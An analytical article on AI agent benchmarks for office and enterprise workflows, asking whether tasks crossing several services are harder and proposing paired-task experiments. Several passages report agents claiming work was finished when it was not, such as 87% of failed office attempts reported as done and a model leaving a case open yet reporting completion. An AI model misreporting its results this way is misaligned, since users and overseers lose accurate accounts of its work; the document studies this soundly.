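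Zapier's leaderboard still shows the April percentages, which don't describe the December models. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), published on December 8, tested agents on 52 tasks that involved editing files in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agents saw only screenshots. The best models scored 98%, but in 349 (87%) of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported that the work was done and mentioned no limitations.

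The 87% is not directly comparable with the April figures, because these tasks don't combine business services and an attempt could lose points for a single wrong cell. The errors also differed. Models often misread a value on the screen and then entered the misread value without further error, so nothing in their own records looked wrong, whereas an agent that has skipped two leads could find the omission by counting. Still, failures have become much rarer in this kind of office work, though most of the remaining ones go unreported.

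Retrying is not a dependable remedy either, since two attempts can agree on a wrong answer. For four models that Artificial Analysis examined, 29% to 54% of the losses were on items the model got wrong in every attempt.

OpenAI says Astra is a third as likely as GPT-5.6 Sol to misrepresent its capabilities and tools. But an agent can describe its tools accurately and still be wrong about whether it has finished a task. AutomationBench ignores the agent's reply, so an agent that admits it couldn't find the routing policy gets the same zero as one that claims to have notified everyone. The benchmark therefore gives developers no direct reason to make agents report their results more accurately.

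### How differently models work

To measure how little the tasks solved by Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro overlapped in April, Shepard and Salimans use the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of tasks that both models solved by the number that at least one of them solved:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

It is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Out of every 1,000 tasks, Opus solved 99 and Gemini 96, and about 29 were the same. At least one model therefore solved 99 + 96 − 29 = 166, and

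J = 29 / 166 ≈ 0.17

This is low, but it's more than chance would produce. If the two models' successes were unrelated, they would share only about

1,000 × 0.099 × 0.096 ≈ 9.5 tasks

so some tasks were easier for both. Part of the disagreement is also luck, because each model attempted each task once. A second run of Opus would probably have solved a somewhat different set from the first. Without that comparison, we can't say how much of the low overlap reflects different skills.

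Using both models and keeping the better result would have raised the success rate from 9.9% to 16.6%. But someone would have to know which result was better, and both agents would usually have reported success.

The models also divide their work differently. A turn, or step, can contain several tool calls.

| Model | Test | Turns per task | Calls per task | Calls per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
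| Claude Opus 4.7 | Zapier, April | 12.6 | 29.8 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Zapier, April | 15.4 | 43.9 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Zapier, April | 21.8 | 35.4 | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Artificial Analysis, July | 14 | 35 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | Artificial Analysis, July | 25 | 49 | 2.0 |

The Claude models took few turns and made several calls in each. Gemini 3.1 Pro worked more gradually and could use each result to choose the next call. The GPT models made the most calls. Artificial Analysis points out that GPT-5.5 made 40% more calls than Opus 4.8 but had only 20% more guardrail violations. Its individual calls were therefore no more likely to break a rule.

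A low number of turns can mean that a model is efficient or that it stops too early. Grok 4.3 took the fewest turns in July, 13 on average, and scored below models that took more. Artificial Analysis suspects that it declared tasks complete prematurely. Opus 4.8 took only one more turn and came within 0.1 points of first place. On APEX-Agents, Fable 5 averaged 22.6 steps, compared with 59.4 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and used 70% fewer tokens. Gemini scored 4.6 points higher, but the margins of error overlap, so the extra steps may not have helped.

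### Handing work to another agent

All these suites give one agent access to every service it needs. EntCollabBench, which Yu and colleagues published in May 2026, divides access among 11 agents in six departments. For example, the personnel specialist can use the personnel system but not the code repositories. The operational agents share email, a calendar, a chat tool and a document store. When a job needs a system that an agent can't use, the agent has to pass the job to the right agent with enough information to do it. Each agent has its own memory, so the receiving agent has only the information in the message.

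The benchmark has 300 tasks, each involving at least two departments. In 200 of them, agents change business records. In the other 100, specialists in finance, law or procurement decide whether a request complies with company policy. Three language models compare each agent's actions with a reference solution and with the database changes, then grade the agent by majority vote. A task counts as completed only if every agent involved has done its part.

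DeepSeek V4 Pro had the best overall score, 62.0%, followed by DeepSeek V4 Flash with 57.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 52.7%. Strong models often passed more than 80% of the individual roles but were much worse at completing the whole job together.

The 40 longest record-changing tasks each have three stages: creating the records, solving the technical problem, and informing people and closing the case. If one stage fails, the later ones count as failed too. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 94 of the 120 stages (78.3%) but only 20 of the 40 tasks. It passed the final stage only in those 20 tasks, so its other 74 passes came from the first two stages, out of a possible 80. At least 34 tasks therefore reached the final stage, and at least 14 of them failed there. GPT-5.4 passed 41.7% of the stages but completed only two tasks.

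Agents made mistakes in the final stage, which consists largely of emails, calendar entries and chat messages, even though these look easier than repairing a system. They used the wrong sender, confused account keys with email addresses, or treated a pronoun in the request as the name of a chat channel. GPT-5.4 had particular trouble with these messages.

Many other failures began with the handoff between agents. Some agents never passed the job on, and others did so before the necessary work was ready. For example, an agent might ask the knowledge-base specialist to publish an article without including its text, in which case the specialist can't succeed, however capable the model is. The specialist had the lowest pass rate among the operational agents, partly because it often comes at the end of the chain. It did considerably better when it received the user's request directly.

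Agents also chose the right tool but gave it the wrong value, such as marking a solution as "suggested" when it had been "applied". In the approval tasks, some found the relevant rule but never reached a decision. MiMo-V2-Flash reread the same policy documents, sometimes until its context window was full. The best models got about 80% of single-stage approvals right, but no model completed more than 40% of multi-stage ones.

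DeepSeek V4 Pro avoided some of these failures by checking records repeatedly and consulting the next agent before making a change, which used many more tokens. But using more tokens didn't reliably improve results across the 12 models. The main results don't include a single agent with access to everything, so they don't measure how much harder the tasks became when the work was divided.

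## Whether crossing services is what makes the tasks hard

Like EntCollabBench, benchmarks that combine services don't show how much of the difficulty comes from combining them. Compared with a single-API task, a cross-service task usually needs more calls, contains more misleading records and depends on more company rules. The agent often gets no credit unless every assertion passes. Any of these differences could lower the score, even for an agent that has no trouble combining services.

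Isolating the effect of crossing services would require an experiment that varies only the number of services. None of the comparisons below quite does this, but together they show which explanations are plausible.

### One, two and three applications

*OfficeBench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) groups 300 office tasks by the number of applications they require: 93 need one, 95 need two and 112 need three. The agent works with Word, Excel, PDF files, email, a calendar and a few other tools, and a program checks the resulting files. The models tested are long out of date, but the pattern in their results is still informative.

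| | One application | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Omni | 64.5% | 60.0% | 21.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0% | 50.6% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 41.9% | 32.6% | 7.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 39.8% | 41.1% | 5.4% |
| Two graduate students | 96% | 96% | 88% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to the models' limited ability to handle workflows with several applications, but most of the decline comes with the third application. From one application to two, GPT-4 Omni lost only 4.5 points, which could easily be chance in groups of this size, and Llama 3 gained slightly. If crossing between applications were the main obstacle, scores should have fallen more when the second was added.

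Another possible explanation is that annotators made the three-application tasks by extending two-application ones, which added steps and results to check. In one task, for example, the agent must read a list of participants in Excel and create a calendar event for a training session for each of them. In the extended version, it must also email the details to every participant. Such additions are hard to avoid, because an application only counts as necessary if the agent has something to do in it.

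A rough calculation shows how much the extra work could explain. Suppose the added part is as hard as a whole one-application task, and success on it is independent of success on the rest. GPT-4 Omni would then solve

0.600 × 0.645 ≈ 0.39

or 39% of the three-application tasks. It solved 21%, so on these assumptions the extra work explains a little over half of the drop from 60%. Crossing may explain the rest, or the added parts may be harder than a typical one-application task.

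OfficeBench is also an imperfect model of cross-service work because its applications share one file system. An agent that moves from Excel to Word gets new operations, but it doesn't have to match a customer across two separate databases.

Wang and colleagues also tested two ways of showing agents the available operations. Normally, the agent sees only the current application's operations and a command for switching to another application. In the other version, the prompt lists every application's operations at once. GPT-4 Omni solved 81 of the 207 tasks that needed more than one application with switching and 74 with the full list, and switching used about a third fewer tokens per step. Llama 3, however, solved 45 of these tasks with switching and 50 with the full list. The team concludes that switching works better, but the results on these tasks are mixed. The experiment also varies only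 how the agent sees its operations, so it can't show how much harder tasks become when they need more applications.

### Newer comparisons

*VitaBench* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on food delivery, restaurant visits and travel bookings. The best models completed about 30% of the tasks that combined these areas and less than 50% of the tasks confined to one.

*When Agents Fail* (2026) repeated the test with other combinations of model and harness, using 100 tasks for each area and 100 that combined all three. The combined tasks were the hardest for every configuration. Averaged over four attempts, the best score on them was 20.8 points below the best score in a single area. The gap shrank to 13 points when one success in four attempts was enough to count a task as solved. Part of the gap therefore comes from tasks that agents can solve but don't solve reliably. Longer tasks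 would produce this pattern because they offer more chances for a mistake, but crossing services might also produce it.

Length is easier to examine in *MAS-Bench* (2025), which tests agents that operate a phone. It has 92 tasks in one application and 47 that cross applications. People needed an average of 9.3 steps for the former and 17.7 for the latter. If every step has the same chance of success, q, an agent completes a task of n steps with probability qⁿ. An agent that completes 51.1% of the shorter tasks should then complete

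0.511^(17.7/9.3) ≈ 0.28

or 28% of the longer ones, even if crossing adds no difficulty.

| Agent | One application | Several applications | Prediction from length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| T3A | 51.1% | 34.0% | 28% |
| MobileAgentV2 | 44.6% | 17.0% | 21% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 40.2% | 8.5% | 18% |

T3A did better than predicted, while MobileAgentV2 fell short by about two tasks and GUI-Owl-7B by about four. The prediction is crude because steps are not equally risky, but task length could explain most of the decline for all three agents.

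*MCP-Bench* (2025) adds ten irrelevant MCP servers to every task, so the number of distractors is the same for single-server and multi-server tasks. It has 56 single-server tasks, 30 with two servers and 18 with three. GPT-5 scored about 0.75 out of 1 on both kinds of task. Weaker models scored slightly lower on multi-server tasks. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.438 to 0.415, and Nova Micro from 0.520 to 0.471.

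These small losses may understate how much difficulty crossing services adds. The score combines ratings from a model with checks on the form of the calls, so an agent that misses a link between servers may lose only part of the credit. Most of the servers also supply information, such as medical or financial data, so agents seldom have to make records in different services agree.

### What hints remove

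The most direct evidence about AutomationBench comes from two tests that Shepard and Salimans ran alongside the main one. They built a set of simpler workflows with explicit instructions and without the usual noise. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 97% of these, compared with 1.5% of the regular tasks. This confirms that a small model can operate the harness and the simulated services. It doesn't isolate the effect of crossing services, because the simpler workflows leave out most of what makes the regular ones hard.

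The other test used the hints that raised the scores of small models such as Haiku to around 80–100% on the regular tasks. Each hint sheet names the endpoints to call and gives clues about their parameters, but doesn't give the parameter values. An agent that had the values could skip some of the calls, so the team left them out and audited the hints for violations of this rule.

In the Meridian task, for instance, such a sheet might include instructions to search the inbox before sending the notices and to look up support cases by account. The agent would still have to find, read and apply the routing email.

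| Part of the task | Effect of the hints |
|---|---|
| Finding the right endpoint | Removed |
| Working out which service holds a fact | Mostly removed, since each endpoint belongs to a service |
| Remembering every step | Mostly removed |
| Choosing between conflicting records | Depends on the clue |
| Carrying values from one service to another | Left |
| Making messages and records agree | Left |
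| Satisfying every assertion | Left |

An agent with hints uses as many services as one without them and is scored just as strictly. The high scores with hints therefore suggest that even a small model can usually copy an amount from a CRM to a spreadsheet and then into an email. Its main difficulty is deciding where to look and what to do. Haiku reached only 3.8% when given just the necessary Zapier tools, so knowing which tools to use is not enough.

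The hints may remove some of the difficulty that crossing services adds. More services mean more places where a policy might be, and the hints identify which ones to check. But a single service can also have many places to look, and an agent can overlook a table in a large CRM as easily as an inbox. The hint test can't show whether the same records are harder to find when they are spread across three services.

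### Hard tasks within one business function

In OfficePrism, Liu and colleagues argue for testing one business function before testing combinations. A low score on a task that spans finance and personnel could mean that the agent can't coordinate the two, or that it can't do the finance work. In their example of a task within a single function, IT, an employee wants an out-of-office message set for the head of the design department. The agent has to find the department, its head and that person's main email account before it can update the account.

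OfficePrism's 420 tasks have three levels:

| Level | What the task requires | Tasks | Average calls in the reference solution | Median pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | One direct request | 105 | 1.50 | 83.8% |
| L2 | A chain in which a later call uses an earlier result | 140 | 3.34 | 71.8% |
| L3 | At least two complications, such as a filter, a condition or a check after a change | 175 | 7.66 | 56.6% |

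Across 124 configurations of model, harness and interface, the overall pass rate ranged from 22.6% to 76.4%, with a median of 67.9%. Every configuration did best on L1, and 122 did better on L2 than on L3. The median drop from L1 to L3 was 27.5 points, although each task stayed within one business function. A drop as large as the one in *When Agents Fail* can therefore occur without any crossing.

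The levels differ in length as well as structure, so they don't isolate the effect of structure. L3 requests average 209 Chinese characters, compared with 39 for L1, and their expected answers are three times as long. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the levels as a causal scale of difficulty.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* shows a similar spread in customer-relations work. The 16 systems tested passed between 64.32% and 83.60% of 555 tasks. Every system did worse on tasks labelled hard in the paper than on those labelled easy, by 5.4 to 27.4 points. Scores also varied by business domain. Systems averaged 56% on customer support, 21 points lower than on travel, the next hardest domain.

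Systems also scored lower on tasks with explicit prohibitions, meeting all the requirements in 66.8% of attempts, compared with 82.1% on tasks without them. But they respected the prohibitions in 91.2% of attempts, so most of the failed attempts failed for some other reason. The tasks with prohibitions may have been harder in other ways.

### A benchmark with both kinds of task

*EnterpriseOps-Gym* allows a closer comparison, because agents attempt single-domain and cross-domain tasks under the same conditions. Seven of its eight task groups each cover one domain, such as email or IT service management. The eighth, called Hybrid, usually combines two. In one Hybrid task, the agent looks up a product's warranty in a customer-service system. If the warranty lasts beyond 2025, the agent must log a contact with the customer and schedule a discussion in a calendar.

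The agent receives only the tools it needs, out of 512, and database queries check the final records. The average task has 5.3 conditions, all of which must hold. The paper gives results for 16 configurations, using models from 2025. Averaging them by group gives this picture:

| Group | Average steps in the expert solution | Claude Opus 4.5 | Average of 16 configurations | Samples with a policy check |
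|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 6.2 | 51.9% | 44.8% | 12 |
| Drive (files) | 8.7 | 49.5% | 35.3% | 6 |
| Teams (chat) | 9.4 | 50.0% | 34.2% | 8 |
| Calendar | 7.0 | 43.2% | 26.3% | 19 |
| **Hybrid** | 7.8 | 30.7% | 21.6% | 18 |
| Customer service | 12.1 | 34.2% | 18.8% | 120 |
| Human resources | 10.5 | 32.1% | 14.3% | 94 |
| IT service management | 9.0 | 23.8% | 14.2% | 70 |

The paper names Hybrid and IT service management as the hardest groups, based on the best score in each. But Hybrid is in the middle when the groups are ranked by average score. Fifteen of the 16 configurations scored higher on Hybrid than on IT service management, and 14 scored higher on Hybrid than on human resources. The three groups with lower averages than Hybrid all have longer solutions and far more policy checks.

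Crossing services may still make tasks harder. Agents completed far fewer Hybrid tasks than Drive or Teams tasks, even though the Hybrid solutions are shorter. But a Hybrid task can include work from a hard domain. The warranty task, for example, combines customer service and calendar, where agents average 18.8% and 26.3%, and the Hybrid average lies between the two. A proper comparison would match each Hybrid task with single-domain tasks from the domains it combines.

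Matching records and following rules are difficult even within one system, and some of the failures look much like those in cross-service tasks. In one IT task, two incidents at different companies had the same number. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first result, although none of its status, description or assignee matched the request. In a personnel task, a user asked the model to "wrap up" an employee's case and add a survey. The written policy required it to deactivate two remaining tasks, approve the request and close the case. The model created the survey, left the case open and reported that it had finished.

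### Supplying plans and extra tools

*EnterpriseOps-Gym* also tests what happens when the agent receives a plan. The plan came either from a separate run of Claude Sonnet 4.5 or from the human expert who had written the task. The test covers the three groups with the lowest averages, all confined to one domain. Sonnet's own scores as the executing agent were:

| Group | No plan | Model's plan | Expert's plan |
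|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 16.7% | 27.4% | 55.7% |
| IT service management | 17.6% | 22.2% | 33.3% |
| Human resources | 21.6% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

Three weaker models gained 14 to 35 points from the experts' plans. The smallest, Qwen3-4B, then did about as well as the larger ones. When Sonnet also divided the work among subagents, it scored lower than it did with a model's plan alone.

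Extra tools had little effect on Sonnet's score. When it received 5, 10 or 15 additional tools, chosen because they looked relevant, its average score rose in each case, by at most 2.4 points. The agent still had every tool it needed and the list stayed short, so finding the right tools could be harder in other settings.

The paper concludes that planning is the main bottleneck, which is reasonable if "planning" includes interpreting rules. The experts' plans refer to the policies and explain why the steps must come in a certain order, so the agent also learns from them what "wrap up" means. Like the AutomationBench hints, the plans make the agent much more successful, though it still has to do the task itself. But here the agent never has to leave one domain, so the need for such help does not depend on crossing services.

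Scores have since risen. *Learning by Doing* (2026) reports that one model passed 52.8% of 625 *EnterpriseOps-Gym* tasks. Some of the increase comes from corrections to the benchmark, which raised scores by 3.6 to 5.5 points in that study.

The harness also matters for both kinds of task. Esakkiraja and colleagues raised GPT-5.4's score on 103 of the IT service tasks from 23.3% to 43.7% by changing only the harness. They achieved a similar gain on AutomationBench's finance tasks. Some of the accepted changes repaired the tool interface, for example by removing empty arguments that the server would reject. Others stated conventions, such as keeping an incident's priority consistent with its impact and urgency.

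### Why scores from different suites cannot be subtracted

Subtracting a cross-service score from a single-service score does not reliably show how much difficulty crossing services adds, because the result depends entirely on which suites one chooses. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), whose tasks use several real MCP servers, reports pass rates of 78.2% to 82.2% for its top three models.

| Suite | What a task covers | Best score |
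|---|---|---|
| *CRM-Agent-Bench* | One business domain | 83.6% |
| OfficePrism | One business function | 76.4% |
| *MCP-Atlas* | Several servers | 82.2% |
| AutomationBench | Several services | 51.3% |

Subtracting AutomationBench's score from *CRM-Agent-Bench*'s gives a cost of 32 points. Subtracting *MCP-Atlas*'s from OfficePrism's gives minus 6, as if crossing made tasks easier. Each difference mixes many effects:

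S_single − S_cross = C + L + N + R + G + M

Here C is the effect of crossing services, and the other terms are the effects of differences in length, noise, rules, grading and the models tested. One subtraction can't separate these six unknowns. The equation is also too simple, because the effects can reinforce one another. For example, a misleading record may do more harm in a long task.

The suites in the table differ in all these respects. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, the agent can ask a simulated user for missing details. AutomationBench doesn't allow this, and its tasks were deliberately made harder. The suites were also run on different models at different times.

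The model in *Learning by Doing* passed 97.3% of the tasks in AppWorld, many of which combine applications, but only 57.2% of the τ³-bench tasks, in which an agent serves customers of a single bank. A suite can therefore combine applications and still be easy for a current model. The scores can't show that crossing services adds no difficulty, because using the same model on both suites rules out only differences between models, not other differences between the suites.

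### A fair test

A fair test would use pairs of tasks that differ only in where the records are. In one version, a company keeps its orders, refund policy and messages in separate parts of one service. In the other, the orders are in a CRM, the policy is in a document store and the messages are in a chat tool. In both versions, the agent must decide on the same refund, update the order and tell the right colleague.

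Several things have to match within each pair:

- The request, the facts and the rules have the same wording, apart from the names of the services.
- The shortest solution has the same number of calls, including calls to find records.
- The agent has equally many endpoints to choose from, with equally clear descriptions.
- Each version contains the same distractors, in corresponding places.
- The same assertions and guardrails determine success.

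*Anchor* (2026) offers a way to build such pairs. It generates a task's instructions, environment, solution and checker from a single solved specification, which allows controlled comparisons on identical tasks. It compares different ways of operating the software, but a similar generator could keep the interface fixed and vary where the records are stored.

Records in one service often share identifiers, while a CRM and a chat tool may have only a customer's name in common. If a test includes shared identifiers in both the single-service and cross-service versions of a task, it leaves out part of what makes real services hard to combine. If only the single-service version has them, the test measures the difficulty of crossing services and the difficulty of matching records together. The best solution is to run both variants. Familiarity could also skew the comparison, because products such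 as Slack appear in models' training data. Using invented services in both versions would avoid giving either an advantage.

The following numbers are invented to show how to read the results. Suppose an agent attempts 200 pairs once each:

| | Passes with three services | Fails with three services |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes with one service** | 84 | 36 |
| **Fails with one service** | 12 | 68 |

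The agent passes 120 tasks with one service (60%) and 96 with three (48%). Only the 48 pairs with different results contribute to the difference, which is

(36 − 12) / 200 = 0.12

or 12 points. Its standard error is

√(36 + 12 − (36 − 12)² / 200) / 200 ≈ 0.034

so the 95% interval runs from about 5 to 19 points. Crossing has a real cost in this example, but a modest one. If two unrelated suites had shown a gap of 40 points, most of that gap would probably have come from other differences.

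The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. They would not be if many came from the same template, as in WorkBench, which has ten tasks per template according to *WorkBench Revisited* (2026). The analysis would then have to treat each template as a group, which would usually widen the interval.

A second hypothetical experiment could show why crossing services makes tasks harder. The agent would attempt the same pairs again, but the request would now name where each fact is stored.

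| | One service | Three services | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations not named | 60% | 48% | 12 points |
| Locations named | 78% | 75% | 3 points |

Telling the agent where the facts are shrinks the gap between single-service and cross-service tasks from 12 points to 3, so most of the gap comes from having to know where to look. The remaining 3 points, if they aren't chance, would come from work such as carrying values between services. If the gap had stayed at 12 points, the agent's main problem would have been combining the facts after finding them. The table also shows that within a single service, the agent scores 18 points lower when it isn't told the locations, a larger drop than crossing services causes in either row.

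The tasks should be moderately difficult. If an agent passes only 2% of the single-service versions, its pass rate can fall by at most two percentage points on the cross-service versions, however much harder they are. The test should also report the share of assertions passed, because strict pass/fail scoring magnifies small differences.
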